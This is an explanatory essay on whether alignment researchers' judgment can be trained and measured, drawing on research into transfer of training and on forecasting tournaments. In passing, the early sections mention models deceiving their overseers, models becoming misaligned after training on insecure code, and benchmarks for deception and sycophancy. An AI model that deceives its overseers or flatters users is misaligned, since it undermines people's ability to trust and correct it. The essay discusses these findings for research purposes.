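# Can research judgment in alignment be trained and measured?

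## What research judgment is and why alignment gives little feedback on it

Research judgment, often called research taste, is skill at choosing problems, designing experiments and interpreting results before anyone knows the right answer. Every science depends on it, but it is unusually hard to acquire and recognise in AI alignment because people in the field seldom find out whether their larger choices were right.

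AI alignment research tries to make AI systems do what their developers and users intend, and to find out whether a given system does. *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities* (2026) argues that the term covers several aims that can conflict. For instance, work that makes a model hallucinate less might also strengthen the abilities it would need to deceive its overseers. Choosing a research problem therefore means taking a view on which aim matters most.

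Much alignment research is ordinary experiment. Betley and colleagues (2025) further trained language models on computer code with security flaws and found that the models became notably misaligned. Other researchers can rerun that experiment, vary the training data and test rival explanations. "AI safety via debate" (Irving and colleagues, 2018), by contrast, proposes having two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge. The hope is that people can judge an argument about a question they could not have answered alone. AI systems in 2018 were too weak for a realistic trial, so readers had to assess the idea mostly by thinking about it.

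The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025), classifies the first project as empirical alignment research and the second as conceptual. He distinguishes them by how people can check the work, not by the kind of thinking it involves. Einstein's relativity was a conceptual leap, but physicists could test it with predictions and mathematics, so it falls outside Carlsmith's conceptual category. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a conceptual question as one for which nobody has realistic access to the true answer or a widely accepted method for settling it, but on which people can make progress by weighing arguments. Whether humans have free will is an example, while whether a certain chemical causes cancer doesn't qualify, even if the answer takes a long time to find.

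### Narrow and broad definitions

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark for AI models, defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results. Its tasks give the participant a fixed problem, so they test only the second and third abilities. *rTaste* (2026), a study of AI research agents, defines taste as the judgment of which questions and experiments are worth pursuing before their results are known, which is closer to the everyday meaning of the word.

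Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind (which studies what happens inside neural networks), offered a much broader definition in 2025. He defines taste as all the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher through open-ended decisions with no obvious way to find the right answer. Taste in this sense covers choosing a problem, noticing which odd result deserves a second look, sensing that a planned experiment will be inconclusive, and seeing which claim in a mess of findings is the one to tell other people about. It includes both gut feeling and explicit knowledge that a researcher can reason through and explain.

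Nanda keeps his definition broad because he thinks good judgment is a fairly general skill, so that improving one part of it often improves the others. If he is right, a researcher could get better at choosing research directions by practising on quick experiments, and an employer could learn about the first skill by testing the second. The three-part definition doesn't imply that the parts improve together, and Jaffe and Sherburn caution that, in AI models, problem selection may improve more slowly than the skills they measure. Nanda himself says that taste often translates poorly from other research fields, so the skill is general only up to a point, which has to be found empirically.

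### Tactical and strategic judgment

Nanda also separates kinds of taste by how long feedback takes. Tactical judgments, about which experiment to run next or how to read a result, get feedback within minutes to days. Strategic judgments, about which problem or direction to pursue, get it after months or years, if at all.

TasteVal contains a good example of tactical judgment. Training a neural network involves chance, so the same recipe run twice gives slightly different scores. In the transcripts Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, the strongest human participants measured this run-to-run spread in their first experiment. Later they dismissed any improvement from a single run that was smaller than the spread. A participant who skips this step may spend a few hours pursuing an improvement that is only noise, though one repeat run is often enough to reveal the mistake.

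Nanda's own team is an example of the strategic kind. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes how the team moved during 2025 from an ambitious programme of reverse-engineering neural networks to work on problems it considers critical for making advanced AI go well. The team now measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal and give an empirical result. Nanda's *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* sets out case studies that influenced the change, so the team did get feedback of a sort and acted on it. But nobody can observe what the older programme would have produced with more time, and the new direction is itself a strategic judgment that has not yet been shown to be right or wrong.

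### Why strategic choices get so little feedback

Alignment researchers cannot safely observe the outcome that matters most. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, compares alignment with research on AI capabilities. A capabilities researcher trains a model, scores it on a benchmark, changes the training and repeats. The corresponding signal in alignment would be whether a deployed model takes harmful misaligned actions, but researchers cannot test this by putting an advanced system in a position to do serious damage. Often the system of concern does not exist yet. Researchers instead use proxies, such as honesty tests, probes of a model's internal activity, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how well these proxies predict the real outcome, and they get no score for that judgment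 either.

Bowkis and colleagues distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, which have answers people can verify, from "fuzzy" tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which reasonable experts may disagree. They count steering a body of research, including deciding whether a direction is worth pursuing, among the fuzzy tasks on which human judgment is systematically flawed. Their historical example is the luminiferous aether, the medium that nineteenth-century physicists believed light waves travelled through. Belief in it was widespread despite the lack of evidence, and lasted until the Michelson–Morley experiments of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905 dislodged it.

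Physics still did very well. When hypotheses are easy to test, repeated testing corrects mistaken choices, so a field can progress even if its researchers are poor at choosing directions. Bowkis and colleagues argue that alignment cannot rely on repeated testing in the same way, since an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system before anyone catches the error. If they are right, alignment researchers need good strategic judgment more than most scientists do and have fewer chances to acquire it.

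Feedback is slow even for ideas that researchers can test. Chris Olah, an interpretability researcher, notes in *Research Taste Exercises* that truly testing an idea often takes several months of work. The result is then hard to interpret, because a good idea can fail through poor execution and a mediocre one can succeed by luck. Conceptual proposals may take even longer to test. Carlsmith points out that experiments on scalable oversight, a family of methods that includes debate, became practical only as AI systems grew more capable.

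A researcher who picks one project out of ten also gets feedback only on that one, so even a clear success doesn't show whether another choice would have been better. Olah advises researchers to watch what happens when someone else tries an idea they also had, which can sometimes provide part of the missing feedback, but only for ideas that somebody tries.

In the meantime, people rely on each other's opinions. Olah's first exercise is to have a respected mentor rate a list of ideas from 1 to 10, though he acknowledges that the rating is a low-effort proxy for doing the work. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), which tests whether AI models can judge safety research proposals, also treats experienced researchers' preferences as the correct answers, because there is no firmer standard for questions such as forecasting the risks of future systems. Citations have a similar weakness, since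 they measure how much other researchers used a paper. Approval is still informative. Cooper and colleagues argue that people can often agree on whether an argument is good while disagreeing about its conclusion, and a sound objection from a colleague is real feedback. But researchers who share a mistaken assumption will also approve of work that makes it, and newcomers who learn from their approval will adopt the same assumption.

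### Where alignment does have a clear score

None of this holds for every alignment project. Carlsmith notes that researchers can inspect AI models' behaviour and internals and run experiments at computer speed, which gives them better experimental access than most biologists have. Some problems also have what he calls a "number go up" quality, meaning that progress can be tracked with a metric.

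In Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (April 2026), a weak model teaches a stronger one, as a stand-in for humans supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. The score, "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model ends up no better than its teacher and 1 if it reaches its full potential. Two human researchers reached 0.23 in seven days. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6, proposing and testing their own ideas, reached 0.97 after five more days. This score quickly shows whether an idea worked on the test. Anthropic chose the problem for this reason, and says that most alignment problems are not nearly as neat.

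The score also had limits. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production training system, the improvement was not statistically significant. Anthropic suggests this may be because it used simple scoring and tried only one idea. In August 2026 Anthropic extended the approach to ten kinds of alignment failure, including deception and sycophancy, each with its own benchmarks. It again described such tests as proxies for real-world misalignment. Fast scores of this kind are good for training and testing tactical judgment, but someone still has to decide whether a score is worth raising.

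### Terms for learning and measurement

Claims that training improves judgment usually depend on transfer, which means that practice on one task improves performance on another. A researcher who practises predicting the results of one kind of training experiment, and then predicts similar experiments better, shows near transfer. Choosing better research directions as a result of the same practice would be far transfer, because the new task differs in content and setting. Effect size measures how large an improvement is, often in standard deviations, the usual measure of how widely scores spread. A course that raises the average score on a reasoning test from 60 to 65 points, where the standard deviation is 10, has an effect size of 0.5.

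Measuring judgment raises separate problems, one of which is that inter-rater agreement and reliability can differ widely. Inter-rater agreement is how often independent judges give the same verdict on the same item, and reliability is whether a measure gives the same result when repeated. In *TasteBench*, a food science benchmark of literal taste, agreement among members of a tasting panel was only 0.077, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Yet the panel's averaged rankings had a reliability of 0.825, estimated by comparing one half of the panel with the other, because averaging cancelled out much of the individual noise.

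Validity is whether a measure tracks what it is meant to track. Anthropic measured 0.97 on the test models, but that score was a doubtful guide to how the method would perform in production. High reliability does not guarantee validity, since a panel of experts can be consistently wrong. The problem is common in AI research. In *Measuring what matters*, Bean, Hafner and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 benchmarks from leading conferences and found that very few rigorously evaluated AI capabilities.

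### How many choices it takes to recognise good judgment

Suppose a researcher repeatedly chooses between two projects, and someone later establishes which was the better one. A coin would be right half the time. The number of choices it takes to tell the researcher from the coin follows from a standard formula in NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook. With the coin's success rate of 0.5 filled in, the formula becomes

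$$N \ge \left(\frac{0.5\,a + b\sqrt{r(1-r)}}{r-0.5}\right)^2$$

Here $N$ is the number of choices and $r$ is the researcher's true success rate. The constant $a$ is 1.96 for a two-sided test that wrongly finds that a coin-flipper differs from chance 5% of the time. The constant $b$ is 0.84 for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference (the test's power). For a researcher who is right 60% of the time, the fraction is about 13.9, so $N$ is its square, about 194. For one who is right 75% of the time, $N$ is about 29. A small correction that NIST also describes raises these figures to 204 and 33.

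| True success rate | Choices with known outcomes | Years, at three choices a year |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 194 | about 65 |
| 75% | 29 | about 10 |

For the reasons above, three scoreable project choices a year is a generous estimate for alignment. The formula also assumes that the choices are independent, but projects within one agenda tend to succeed or fail together, so there are fewer independent tests than projects.

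The short run matters most to people who hire or fund researchers. After five years at this pace, a researcher has made fifteen choices. Someone who chooses correctly 60% of the time would get nine right on average, but someone flipping a coin would get nine or more right about 30% of the time. A good five-year record is therefore weak evidence of modest skill, though it would start to reveal exceptional skill. Groups are easier to assess than individuals. Sixty-five graduates of a training programme would make about 195 choices in a year. If someone could score those choices, they would be enough to detect whether the graduates beat chance as a group, but not to tell which of them had the skill.

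Having so few outcomes also limits learning. A researcher who looks back over fifteen outcomes has no more hits and misses to go on than an outside examiner does, and can easily credit a rule of thumb that made no difference. People can also learn by asking why a project failed, hearing a mentor's reasons, or studying other people's projects, and Nanda advises this sort of reflection. How much it makes up for the lack of outcomes is uncertain, because the explanations mostly go unchecked.

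Most of these limits don't apply to tactical judgment. A researcher who writes down a prediction before one experiment each working day collects 194 scored predictions in about nine months. These are enough for both practice and measurement, but they are relevant to strategic judgment only to the extent that tactical skill carries over to it.

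## Experiments on whether trained reasoning carries over to new subjects

*The Effects of Graduate Training on Reasoning* (Lehman, Lempert and Nisbett, 1988) traces the idea that studying one subject improves thinking about others back to Plato, who held that arithmetic made even dull pupils quicker. The theory is known as formal discipline, and later educators extended it to logic, Latin and Greek. Anyone who expects a general reasoning course to improve a researcher's choice of problems is relying on a version of this theory.

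The American psychologists Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) ran some of the first experiments on the theory. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, they tested people on one task, trained them on a similar one, and then repeated the original test. In one exercise, people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. In another, people guessed the areas of rectangles between 10 and 100 square centimetres and learned the true area after each guess. After one to two thousand guesses, all but one had improved more on shapes like the practised ones than on other shapes. Thorndike and Woodworth concluded that practice improves performance on a new task only where the tasks share identical elements.

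The participant who didn't fit the pattern had noticed that they usually guessed too low and learned to correct for it, which helped with every shape. Thorndike and Woodworth counted this correction as an identical element too. So an element can be as narrow as the look of a rectangle or as broad as a rule for correcting one's own errors. With only six participants, their experiments could not settle which kinds of element people carry from one subject to another, and most later research on transfer is about that question.

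### Knowing a solution and noticing that it applies

In *Analogical Problem Solving*, Gick and Holyoak (1980) gave people a story and then a medical problem with the same kind of solution. In the story, a general captures a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers along many roads at once. In the problem, a doctor has rays that can destroy a stomach tumour, but rays strong enough to do so would also destroy the healthy tissue in their path. The solution is to aim several weak rays from different directions so that they meet at the tumour.

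Pedone and colleagues (2001), summarising these experiments and a 1983 follow-up, report that about 10% of people found the converging-rays solution without reading any story, and about 30% found it after reading about the general. When the experimenters hinted that the story might help, roughly another 50% solved the problem. The story therefore raised the success rate by about 20 percentage points without the hint and about 70 points with it. Bauernschmidt, in *Analogical problem solving and prospective memory*, repeated the 1980 experiment and also found that the hint made a significant difference.

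Most of the people who failed had understood the story well enough to use it but didn't think of it, even though they had read it in the same session. Catrambone and Holyoak (1989) note that novices in statistics and computer programming often use one example problem as a guide to another. Unprompted transfer is much rarer when the problems come from different fields and look different on the surface. Researchers often face such problems, with nobody to hint that something they already know would help.

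Barnett and Ceci (2002), in *When and where do we apply what we learn?*, argue that a century of debate about far transfer made little progress because researchers were comparing different kinds of distance. They list nine dimensions. Three concern what people learn, such as how much they must remember unaided. The other six concern context: the subject matter, the place, the time that has passed, the purpose of the task, the social setting, and the form of the task. The tumour problem is far from the fortress story in subject matter but close in time, place and purpose. A reasoning course for alignment researchers would have to work across most of these distances together, since they would need to apply it months later, at work, on problems that look nothing like the exercises.

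### Training memory, music and chess

If training could enlarge general mental capacity, the problem of noticing would matter much less. Someone who could hold more information in mind would presumably do better on any task that requires doing so, without having to remember a particular lesson. Working-memory training, in which people practise holding and updating information over a short time, is based on this hope. Some advocates of chess and music lessons for children make a similar claim.

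*Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training* (Sala, Aksayli and colleagues, 2019) combined ten meta-analyses of cognitive training programmes, with 21,968 participants. Several of the meta-analyses drew on earlier reviews by Sala and his teammate Fernand Gobet. The typical study had about 20 people in each group and tested them immediately after training.

The results depended heavily on the choice of control group. If the control group does nothing, the trained group may do better because its members got more attention or expected to improve. An active control group does something else that is engaging and mentally demanding, such as a version of the training that never gets harder. Sala and colleagues also corrected for publication bias, which arises because small studies with positive results are more likely to be published. The table gives the average gains in standard deviations.

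| Training and test | Any control group | Active control group | Active control group, corrected for publication bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working memory, tested on other memory tasks (near) | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.19 |
| Working memory, tested on reasoning, language and so on (far) | 0.12 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Music, far transfer | 0.19 | 0.03 | −0.02 |
| Chess, far transfer | 0.13 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| All programmes, far transfer | 0.12 | 0.04 | 0.00 |

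Even the uncorrected far-transfer effect of 0.12 is small, and would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 55th. It shrinks by two thirds when the comparison group does something equally engaging, and correcting for publication bias removes the rest. About two thirds of the near-transfer effect remains after both adjustments.

*Working memory training in typically developing children*, a meta-analysis covering 2,375 children, found that near transfer was greater the more closely the memory test resembled the training, as Thorndike and Woodworth would have expected. Sala and colleagues doubt that even these gains reflect greater working-memory capacity. People with more capacity tend to reason better, so training that increased it should have raised reasoning scores too. Reasoning scores didn't rise, so they think the trainees probably just got better at a certain type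 of memory task.

The zeros in the table are less certain than they look. Only three of the chess studies had active control groups, and the 95% confidence interval for their average runs from −0.15 to 0.25, so a modest benefit is still possible. *Near and far transfer: Is music special?* disputes the music result. It reanalyzes a later review by Sala and Gobet, argues that they left out near-transfer results for the music groups but not for the active control groups, and finds a significant benefit from music training. Barnett and Ceci consider a single effect size for far transfer misguided, so they would also object to the last row of the table.

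Sala and colleagues recommend that professional education concentrate on domain-specific knowledge instead of "allegedly transferable skills". Their data don't support such a broad conclusion, because none of the memory, music or chess programmes taught a general principle of inference and then tested whether people used it elsewhere. Experiments that did so have had better results.

### Teaching a statistical rule

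According to the law of large numbers, a large random sample is usually a better guide to a population than a small one. For *The Effects of Statistical Training on Thinking about Everyday Problems*, Fong, Krantz and Nisbett (1986) taught this law to 347 adults and high school students in New Jersey. Some read a four-page explanation and watched an experimenter draw gumballs from an urn. Some read three worked examples from everyday life, and some did both, in a session of about 25 minutes. They then answered open-ended questions about topics such as slot machines, a basketball recruit and choosing a college.

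Without training, people used some statistical reasoning in 42% of their answers. The explanation alone raised this to 56%, the examples alone to 54%, and the two together to 64%. The share of statistical answers that used the rule properly also rose, from 54% to 71%. Another group read only a one-sentence definition and a brief example, and used statistical reasoning in 44% of their answers, so merely mentioning the rule did not account for the gains.

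In a second experiment, with 166 undergraduates, each trained group saw examples of only one type of problem. One group studied problems with obvious chance, such as lotteries, another studied measurable performance, such as sport, and the third studied personal impressions, such as whether someone would like a college. All three groups improved about as much on the other types as on their own. The theory of identical elements can explain this only if the abstract rule counts as one of the elements.

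In both of these experiments, people took the test straight after the lesson, and the trained groups read in the test booklet that the law of large numbers might help with many of the problems. This hint was much like the one about the general. The results therefore show only that people can learn an abstract rule quickly and use it in unfamiliar subjects when someone tells them to look for it.

Fong and colleagues therefore ran a harder test, disguised as a telephone survey of opinions on sport. They called 193 men enrolled in an introductory statistics course, half in the first week and half in the last. One question asked why baseball's Rookie of the Year usually does worse the next season. The statistical explanation is regression to the mean: a player who wins the award has probably had an unusually good year, and the next year will be closer to his normal level. The share of students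 who gave this kind of answer was 16% at the start of the course and 37% at the end. On a question about early-season batting averages, the share giving a statistical answer rose from 50% to 70%.

The course made no difference on two further questions, one about tie-breaks in squash and one about a study of marriage and athletic performance. Fong and colleagues had no explanation for this. By a standard conversion, the gains on the two questions where the course helped were roughly 0.6 and 0.5 standard deviations. If the other two count as zero, the average gain over all four is a little under 0.3. This figure is rough, and the study had no comparison group of students taking some other course. But nobody had prompted the students or told them what the call was for, so a placebo effect is less likely to explain the gain.

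### Where people fail to see that a rule applies

Across all groups in the New Jersey experiment, people reasoned statistically on 75% of the problems that obviously involved chance, 48% of those about measurable performance and 33% of those about personal impressions. When they did reason statistically, the quality of their answers hardly depended on the type of problem. People had difficulty with the problems about personal impressions mostly because they didn't see that statistical reasoning applied.

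Another experiment by Fong and colleagues changed only whether the problem included a reminder of chance. In the version without one, a traveller has a superb first meal at a restaurant, goes back, and is usually disappointed. Of the undergraduates who had never taken statistics, 5% gave a statistical explanation, suggesting that the first meal might just have been lucky. In the other version, the traveller can't read the menu and orders by dropping a pencil on it. There, 50% of similar students gave a statistical explanation, though their explanations were no better in quality. Among research staff, nearly all with doctorates in science, 80% gave one without the reminder.

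These results fit an earlier proposal in *The Use of Statistical Heuristics in Everyday Inductive Reasoning* (Nisbett, Krantz and colleagues, 1983) that people use rough statistical rules when they can see what is being sampled, when the role of chance is clear, or when their culture treats statistical reasoning as appropriate for the matter. For example, most people recognize that a lottery involves chance but rarely think of their first impression of a restaurant, a colleague or a research idea as a sample of one.

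### What graduate students learn from different subjects

The experiments so far lasted minutes or months. Lehman and colleagues studied the effects of years of training by comparing first-year and third-year graduate students at the University of Michigan, and by testing the same people two years apart. The repeat test included 77 law students, 87 medical students, 24 psychologists and 18 chemists. Some questions were about scientific studies and others about everyday life. One described a 35% rise in bald eagle sightings during an annual bird count. It tested whether students saw that a rise in sightings of other birds would undermine the claim that eagles were becoming more common, because it could mean that more people had joined the count.

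The reported test statistics imply that third-year psychology students scored about 1.3 standard deviations above first-years on these statistical and methodological questions, and third-year medical students about 0.5 above. Law and chemistry students showed no significant improvement. The repeat tests showed the same pattern, and a separate check on medical students found no benefit from taking the test twice.

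Lehman and colleagues attribute the pattern to what each subject teaches. Psychologists and doctors constantly deal with effects that have many possible causes, so they learn about control groups, biased samples and chance variation. Chemists at the time mostly studied systems that behave predictably, and had less need of these ideas. A smaller repeat of the comparison at the University of California, Los Angeles, is consistent with this explanation. The psychology students there improved less than those in Michigan, and Lehman and colleagues traced the difference to the larger share who worked in areas such as physiological psychology. Students in those areas improved little, while those in social and clinical areas did improve.

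The chemistry students serve as a rough active control group because they also spent two years on difficult scientific work. If hard thinking in itself improved reasoning, they should have gained as well. But students chose their own subjects, and those drawn to psychology might have become interested in this kind of question anyway. The chemistry sample was also small, and many of the original students had left the programme.

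Lehman and colleagues also tested logic, using a card puzzle by the psychologist Peter Wason. Four cards show A, B, 4 and 7, and people must turn over only those needed to check the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other. The right choices are A and 7, but few people pick both. Most people solve a version in which every shop receipt over $20 must have a signature on the back. They check the receipts over $20 and the unsigned ones.

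In earlier experiments that Lehman and colleagues describe, a university course in logic did not improve performance on such puzzles, but a brief lesson on how obligations work did. They also found that law, medical and psychology students improved on these puzzles over two years, while chemistry students did not. This result is weaker than the one for statistics because the difference between fields was not statistically significant. Still, the result of the logic course suggests that people can gain little from a general, abstract rule if they don't connect it with the situations they meet.

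### Critical-thinking courses and debiasing games

Most general reasoning courses teach a mixture of skills rather than one rule. *Strategies for Teaching Students to Think Critically*, a 2015 meta-analysis by Philip Abrami and colleagues, combined 341 effect sizes from experiments on this teaching and found an average gain of 0.30 standard deviations. Discussion and work on realistic problems seemed to help, especially when combined with mentoring. The average gain is larger than any in the far-transfer rows for memory, music and chess. But people taking critical thinking tests usually evaluate short arguments, which is close to what students practise in the courses. Much of the gain may therefore be near transfer.

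In a 2016 meta-analysis of 71 studies, *Does College Teach Critical Thinking?*, Christopher Huber and Nathan Kuncel estimated that students' critical thinking improves by about 0.59 standard deviations during an ordinary degree. College doesn't account for all of this gain, because students also grow older and some of the weaker ones drop out. Huber and Kuncel found little sign that programmes devoted specifically to critical thinking added to the long-term gain. A reasoning course for people who already have a science degree may also add little in the long term.

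Debiasing training aims more narrowly to reduce particular errors of judgment. In *Debiasing Decisions* (2015), Carey Morewedge and colleagues gave people a single session with either an instructional video or a computer game that gave them feedback on biased choices they made while playing. One target was confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. The games reduced bias by at least 32% immediately and by at least 24% two months or more later. The videos reduced it by about 19% both times. The delay was much longer than in the laboratory lessons on statistics, but the later tests covered the same biases with similar kinds of question.

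Anne-Laure Sellier, Irene Scopelliti and Morewedge then tested the confirmation-bias training outside the laboratory in *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (2019). They trained 290 graduate students, who also had to solve a business case as part of their courses. The case was modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, and nobody told the students it was connected to the training. Students who trained before solving the case were less likely to choose the inferior option that fitted their initial hypothesis, and their written answers suggested that they had examined the evidence less one-sidedly.

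This is the closest of these experiments to a research decision, since the students had to interpret incomplete data without a prompt. The course timetable, not random assignment, determined who trained first, so other differences between the groups may have contributed to the result. The experiment also tested only one case, and unlike a choice between two research agendas, it had a known better answer that a good reader could find in the materials.

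### Why some training carries over

The experiments suggest that people can carry specific rules into new subjects when they recognise where the rules apply, but that mental exercise does little to increase general capacity. This would explain why the statistics lessons and working-memory training had different results, why psychology students improved and chemistry students did not, and why a hint helped so much with the tumour problem.

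Part of the contrast may come from the choice of tests, however. Fong and colleagues taught a rule and counted how often people used it, whereas the working-memory researchers trained one ability and tested others. If someone taught the law of large numbers and then gave people a general intelligence test, the effect might well be close to zero too. So the two sets of experiments don't show that lessons in reasoning produce a broader improvement than memory exercises do. The lessons may be more useful simply because a rule about evidence applies in more situations than a knack for remembering sequences.

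The claim about capacity is also better supported for short programmes than for long ones. Sala and colleagues accept that years of schooling have a modest but fairly consistent effect on general cognitive ability. A few weeks of training is unlikely to match that, but a whole career of experience might have an effect that these experiments are too short to detect.

Recognition does not fully explain whether skills carry over either. *Children's arithmetic skills do not transfer between applied and academic mathematics* (Banerjee et al., *Nature*, 2025) surveyed 1,436 children who worked in markets in Kolkata and Delhi. Nearly all of them could do complicated sums in their heads when selling goods. They could also solve made-up problems about market sales, so they had not just memorised prices. But they failed at equally hard or easier problems in the abstract form that schools use.

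The researchers also tested 471 children from nearby schools who had no experience of selling. These children were more accurate than the working children on simple abstract sums, but only 1% could solve a market problem that more than a third of the working children got right. Although this was a survey rather than a training experiment, the children had years of practice, and the two kinds of problem were in a sense very similar because the arithmetic was the same.

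The children probably struggled because they had learned methods tied to how problems were presented to them. The market children calculated in their heads, while the school children relied on slow written calculation. A failure to notice that the problem called for arithmetic is a less likely explanation, since a child looking at a written sum presumably knows that it does. So transfer can fail even after people recognise the type of problem, because what they learned does not work in the new form. In the experiments by Fong and colleagues, by contrast, the explanation with the urn gave people the rule in a form that didn't depend on any one setting, and the worked examples showed them how to apply it.

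### What to expect from a reasoning course for alignment researchers

The rules taught in these experiments have many uses in alignment research. A researcher who tries twenty ways of detecting deception in a model and keeps the one with the best score should expect it to do somewhat worse on new data, for the same reason that the Rookie of the Year has a worse second season. If the explanation above is right, a course that taught regression to the mean with varied examples would make researchers more likely to anticipate this drop. It would not improve unrelated skills, such as spotting a hidden assumption in a theoretical argument, unless it taught those too.

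The gains should also be easier to find in tactical judgment than in strategic judgment. Benchmark scores vary visibly from run to run, so people think of chance, as they did with the pencil and the menu. A promising first result from a new research direction is also a small sample, but it usually feels like a discovery. Fong and colleagues' training did improve answers about personal impressions as much as it improved the others, but their participants had just heard that the rule might help. A researcher deciding what to work on for the next two years gets no such reminder.

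Experienced researchers may gain less from training than beginners. *Education and a Civil Society*, from the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, later discussed the restaurant problem and reported that people with science doctorates nearly always give a statistical answer, usually a good one. They may still overlook the same principle in their own projects, where they have a reason to defend a favourite hypothesis. The effect of the hint about the general suggests that a prompt at the right moment might help them more than another lesson. For instance, a proposal form could include questions about how many independent results support the chosen direction and what result would count against it. This idea is extrapolated from puzzles, but it would be easy to try.

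The argument for a general reasoning course assumes that people will learn the rules, apply them to unfamiliar subjects, do so unprompted at work, and choose better research problems as a result. The evidence for the first two steps is good. The telephone survey and the business case give some support for the third, though the survey found no effect on half of its questions. None of these experiments tested the last step. Using sound statistical reasoning more often may lead to better research directions, but choosing a direction also takes technical knowledge, a view of which problems matter, and guesses about future AI systems, which rules of inference can't supply. Probability training for forecasters can at least be scored against real outcomes, whereas rationality workshops generally have the same gap in evidence as a reasoning course.

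A direct test would randomly assign researchers to the reasoning course or to an equally engaging course on something else, such as programming. Months later, judges who did not know which course each researcher had taken would assess the projects the researchers had chosen. Recruiting enough researchers would be difficult. Sala and colleagues calculate that detecting a gain of 0.30 standard deviations, the average for critical-thinking teaching, requires about 175 people in each group, or about 350 alignment researchers in total. The judges would also need a reliable way to tell which projects were better.

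## Forecasting tournaments, where judgment is trained against scored outcomes

In a forecasting tournament, the organisers ask many people how likely something is, wait to see whether it happens, and score the answers, so no judge has to decide whose thinking was better. *Forecasting Tournaments* (Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) notes that everyone competes on equal terms, so a tournament can reveal which people, teams or algorithms are more accurate, and on which topics. Organisers can also train a random half of the participants and see whether their forecasts improve.

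### The Brier score

The usual measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the mean squared gap between forecasts and outcomes, so lower scores are better. An event that happens counts as 1 and one that doesn't counts as 0. Suppose two people give an event probabilities of 0.8 and 0.6. If it happens, the first scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 and the second scores (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16. If it doesn't, they score 0.64 and 0.36, so the bolder forecaster does worse. Someone who always answers 0.5 scores 0.25 whatever happens.

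Forecasters get the best score on average by stating what they really believe. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecaster states $f$, the expected score is

$$p(1-f)^2 + (1-p)f^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The last term is the same for every forecast, and the term before it is zero only when $f = p$. Someone who believes 0.6 but says 0.8 to sound decisive can expect a score of 0.28 instead of 0.24.

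Over many questions, the score reflects two skills. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. Resolution is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, someone who forecasts a 30% chance every day is perfectly calibrated but has no resolution, and scores 0.21. A researcher who gave every proposed experiment the same chance of success could also be well calibrated, but those forecasts wouldn't help them choose between experiments.

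### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, began a tournament in which five university-based groups competed to forecast world events, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 2012. The Good Judgment Project, run by the psychologists Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock and their colleagues, produced the best forecasts in each of the first two years. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes the experiments the project ran during the tournament.

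The project began with 2,246 volunteers. All had at least a bachelor's degree, and nearly two thirds had some postgraduate training, so they were more like researchers than the usual participants in psychology experiments. They could revise their forecasts until a question closed, after 102 days on average. The project paid them for taking part regardless of accuracy, but showed them their scores and published the best on leaderboards.

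In the first year, the project randomly assigned people to one of two kinds of training or to none. It separately assigned them to work alone, to work alone while seeing other people's forecasts, to join a team, or to trade in a prediction market. The training took about 45 minutes. One version taught people to start with how often an event had happened in a reference class (a set of similar past cases), average several estimates, extrapolate trends and watch for overconfidence. The other taught them to imagine more possible futures and question their assumptions. The project combined the two in the second year and kept later versions under an hour.

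*Developing expert political judgment* (Chang et al., 2016) followed the training experiment for four years. Among people working alone, those with probability training had Brier scores 10%, 12%, 6% and 7% better than the untrained group in successive years. The reported results imply effect sizes of roughly 0.5, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.3 standard deviations. The smaller effects match the average for critical-thinking courses, but this experiment tested people on predicting real events rather than on exercises like those in the course.

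The benefit lasted through forecasting seasons of eight to ten months. It may not last much longer without a refresher, since the project trained people at the start of each season and let them review the material.

Training helped partly by reducing overconfidence, but Mellers and colleagues found that it improved resolution as well as calibration. It is harder to tell which lesson mattered. In the fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used. Forecasts that used reference classes were more accurate, but use of a newer set of lessons on political science was not linked to accuracy. Chang and colleagues didn't assign the principles at random, so people may have used reference classes mostly on easier questions.

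Experience alone did much less. People who returned for another season had already seen how dozens of their forecasts turned out, but they were not significantly more accurate than newcomers. Chang and colleagues give practice some credit, because people who made more forecasts per question were more accurate. However, people who revise a forecast also take in fresh news, and the project did not randomly assign how often people revised. If people don't reliably learn to forecast from prompt, clear scores, alignment researchers will probably learn even less from the few ambiguous outcomes they see, unless they are taught how to use them.

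Working in teams helped too. Team members shared news articles, explained their reasoning and criticised each other's arguments. The table gives average Brier scores in the second year, grouped by when people made their forecasts. The project used an older version of the score that counts the gap for both "yes" and "no", so its scores are double those of the version above. Always answering 50% on a yes-or-no question scores 0.50.

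| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, untrained | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, trained | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Team, untrained | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Team, trained | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
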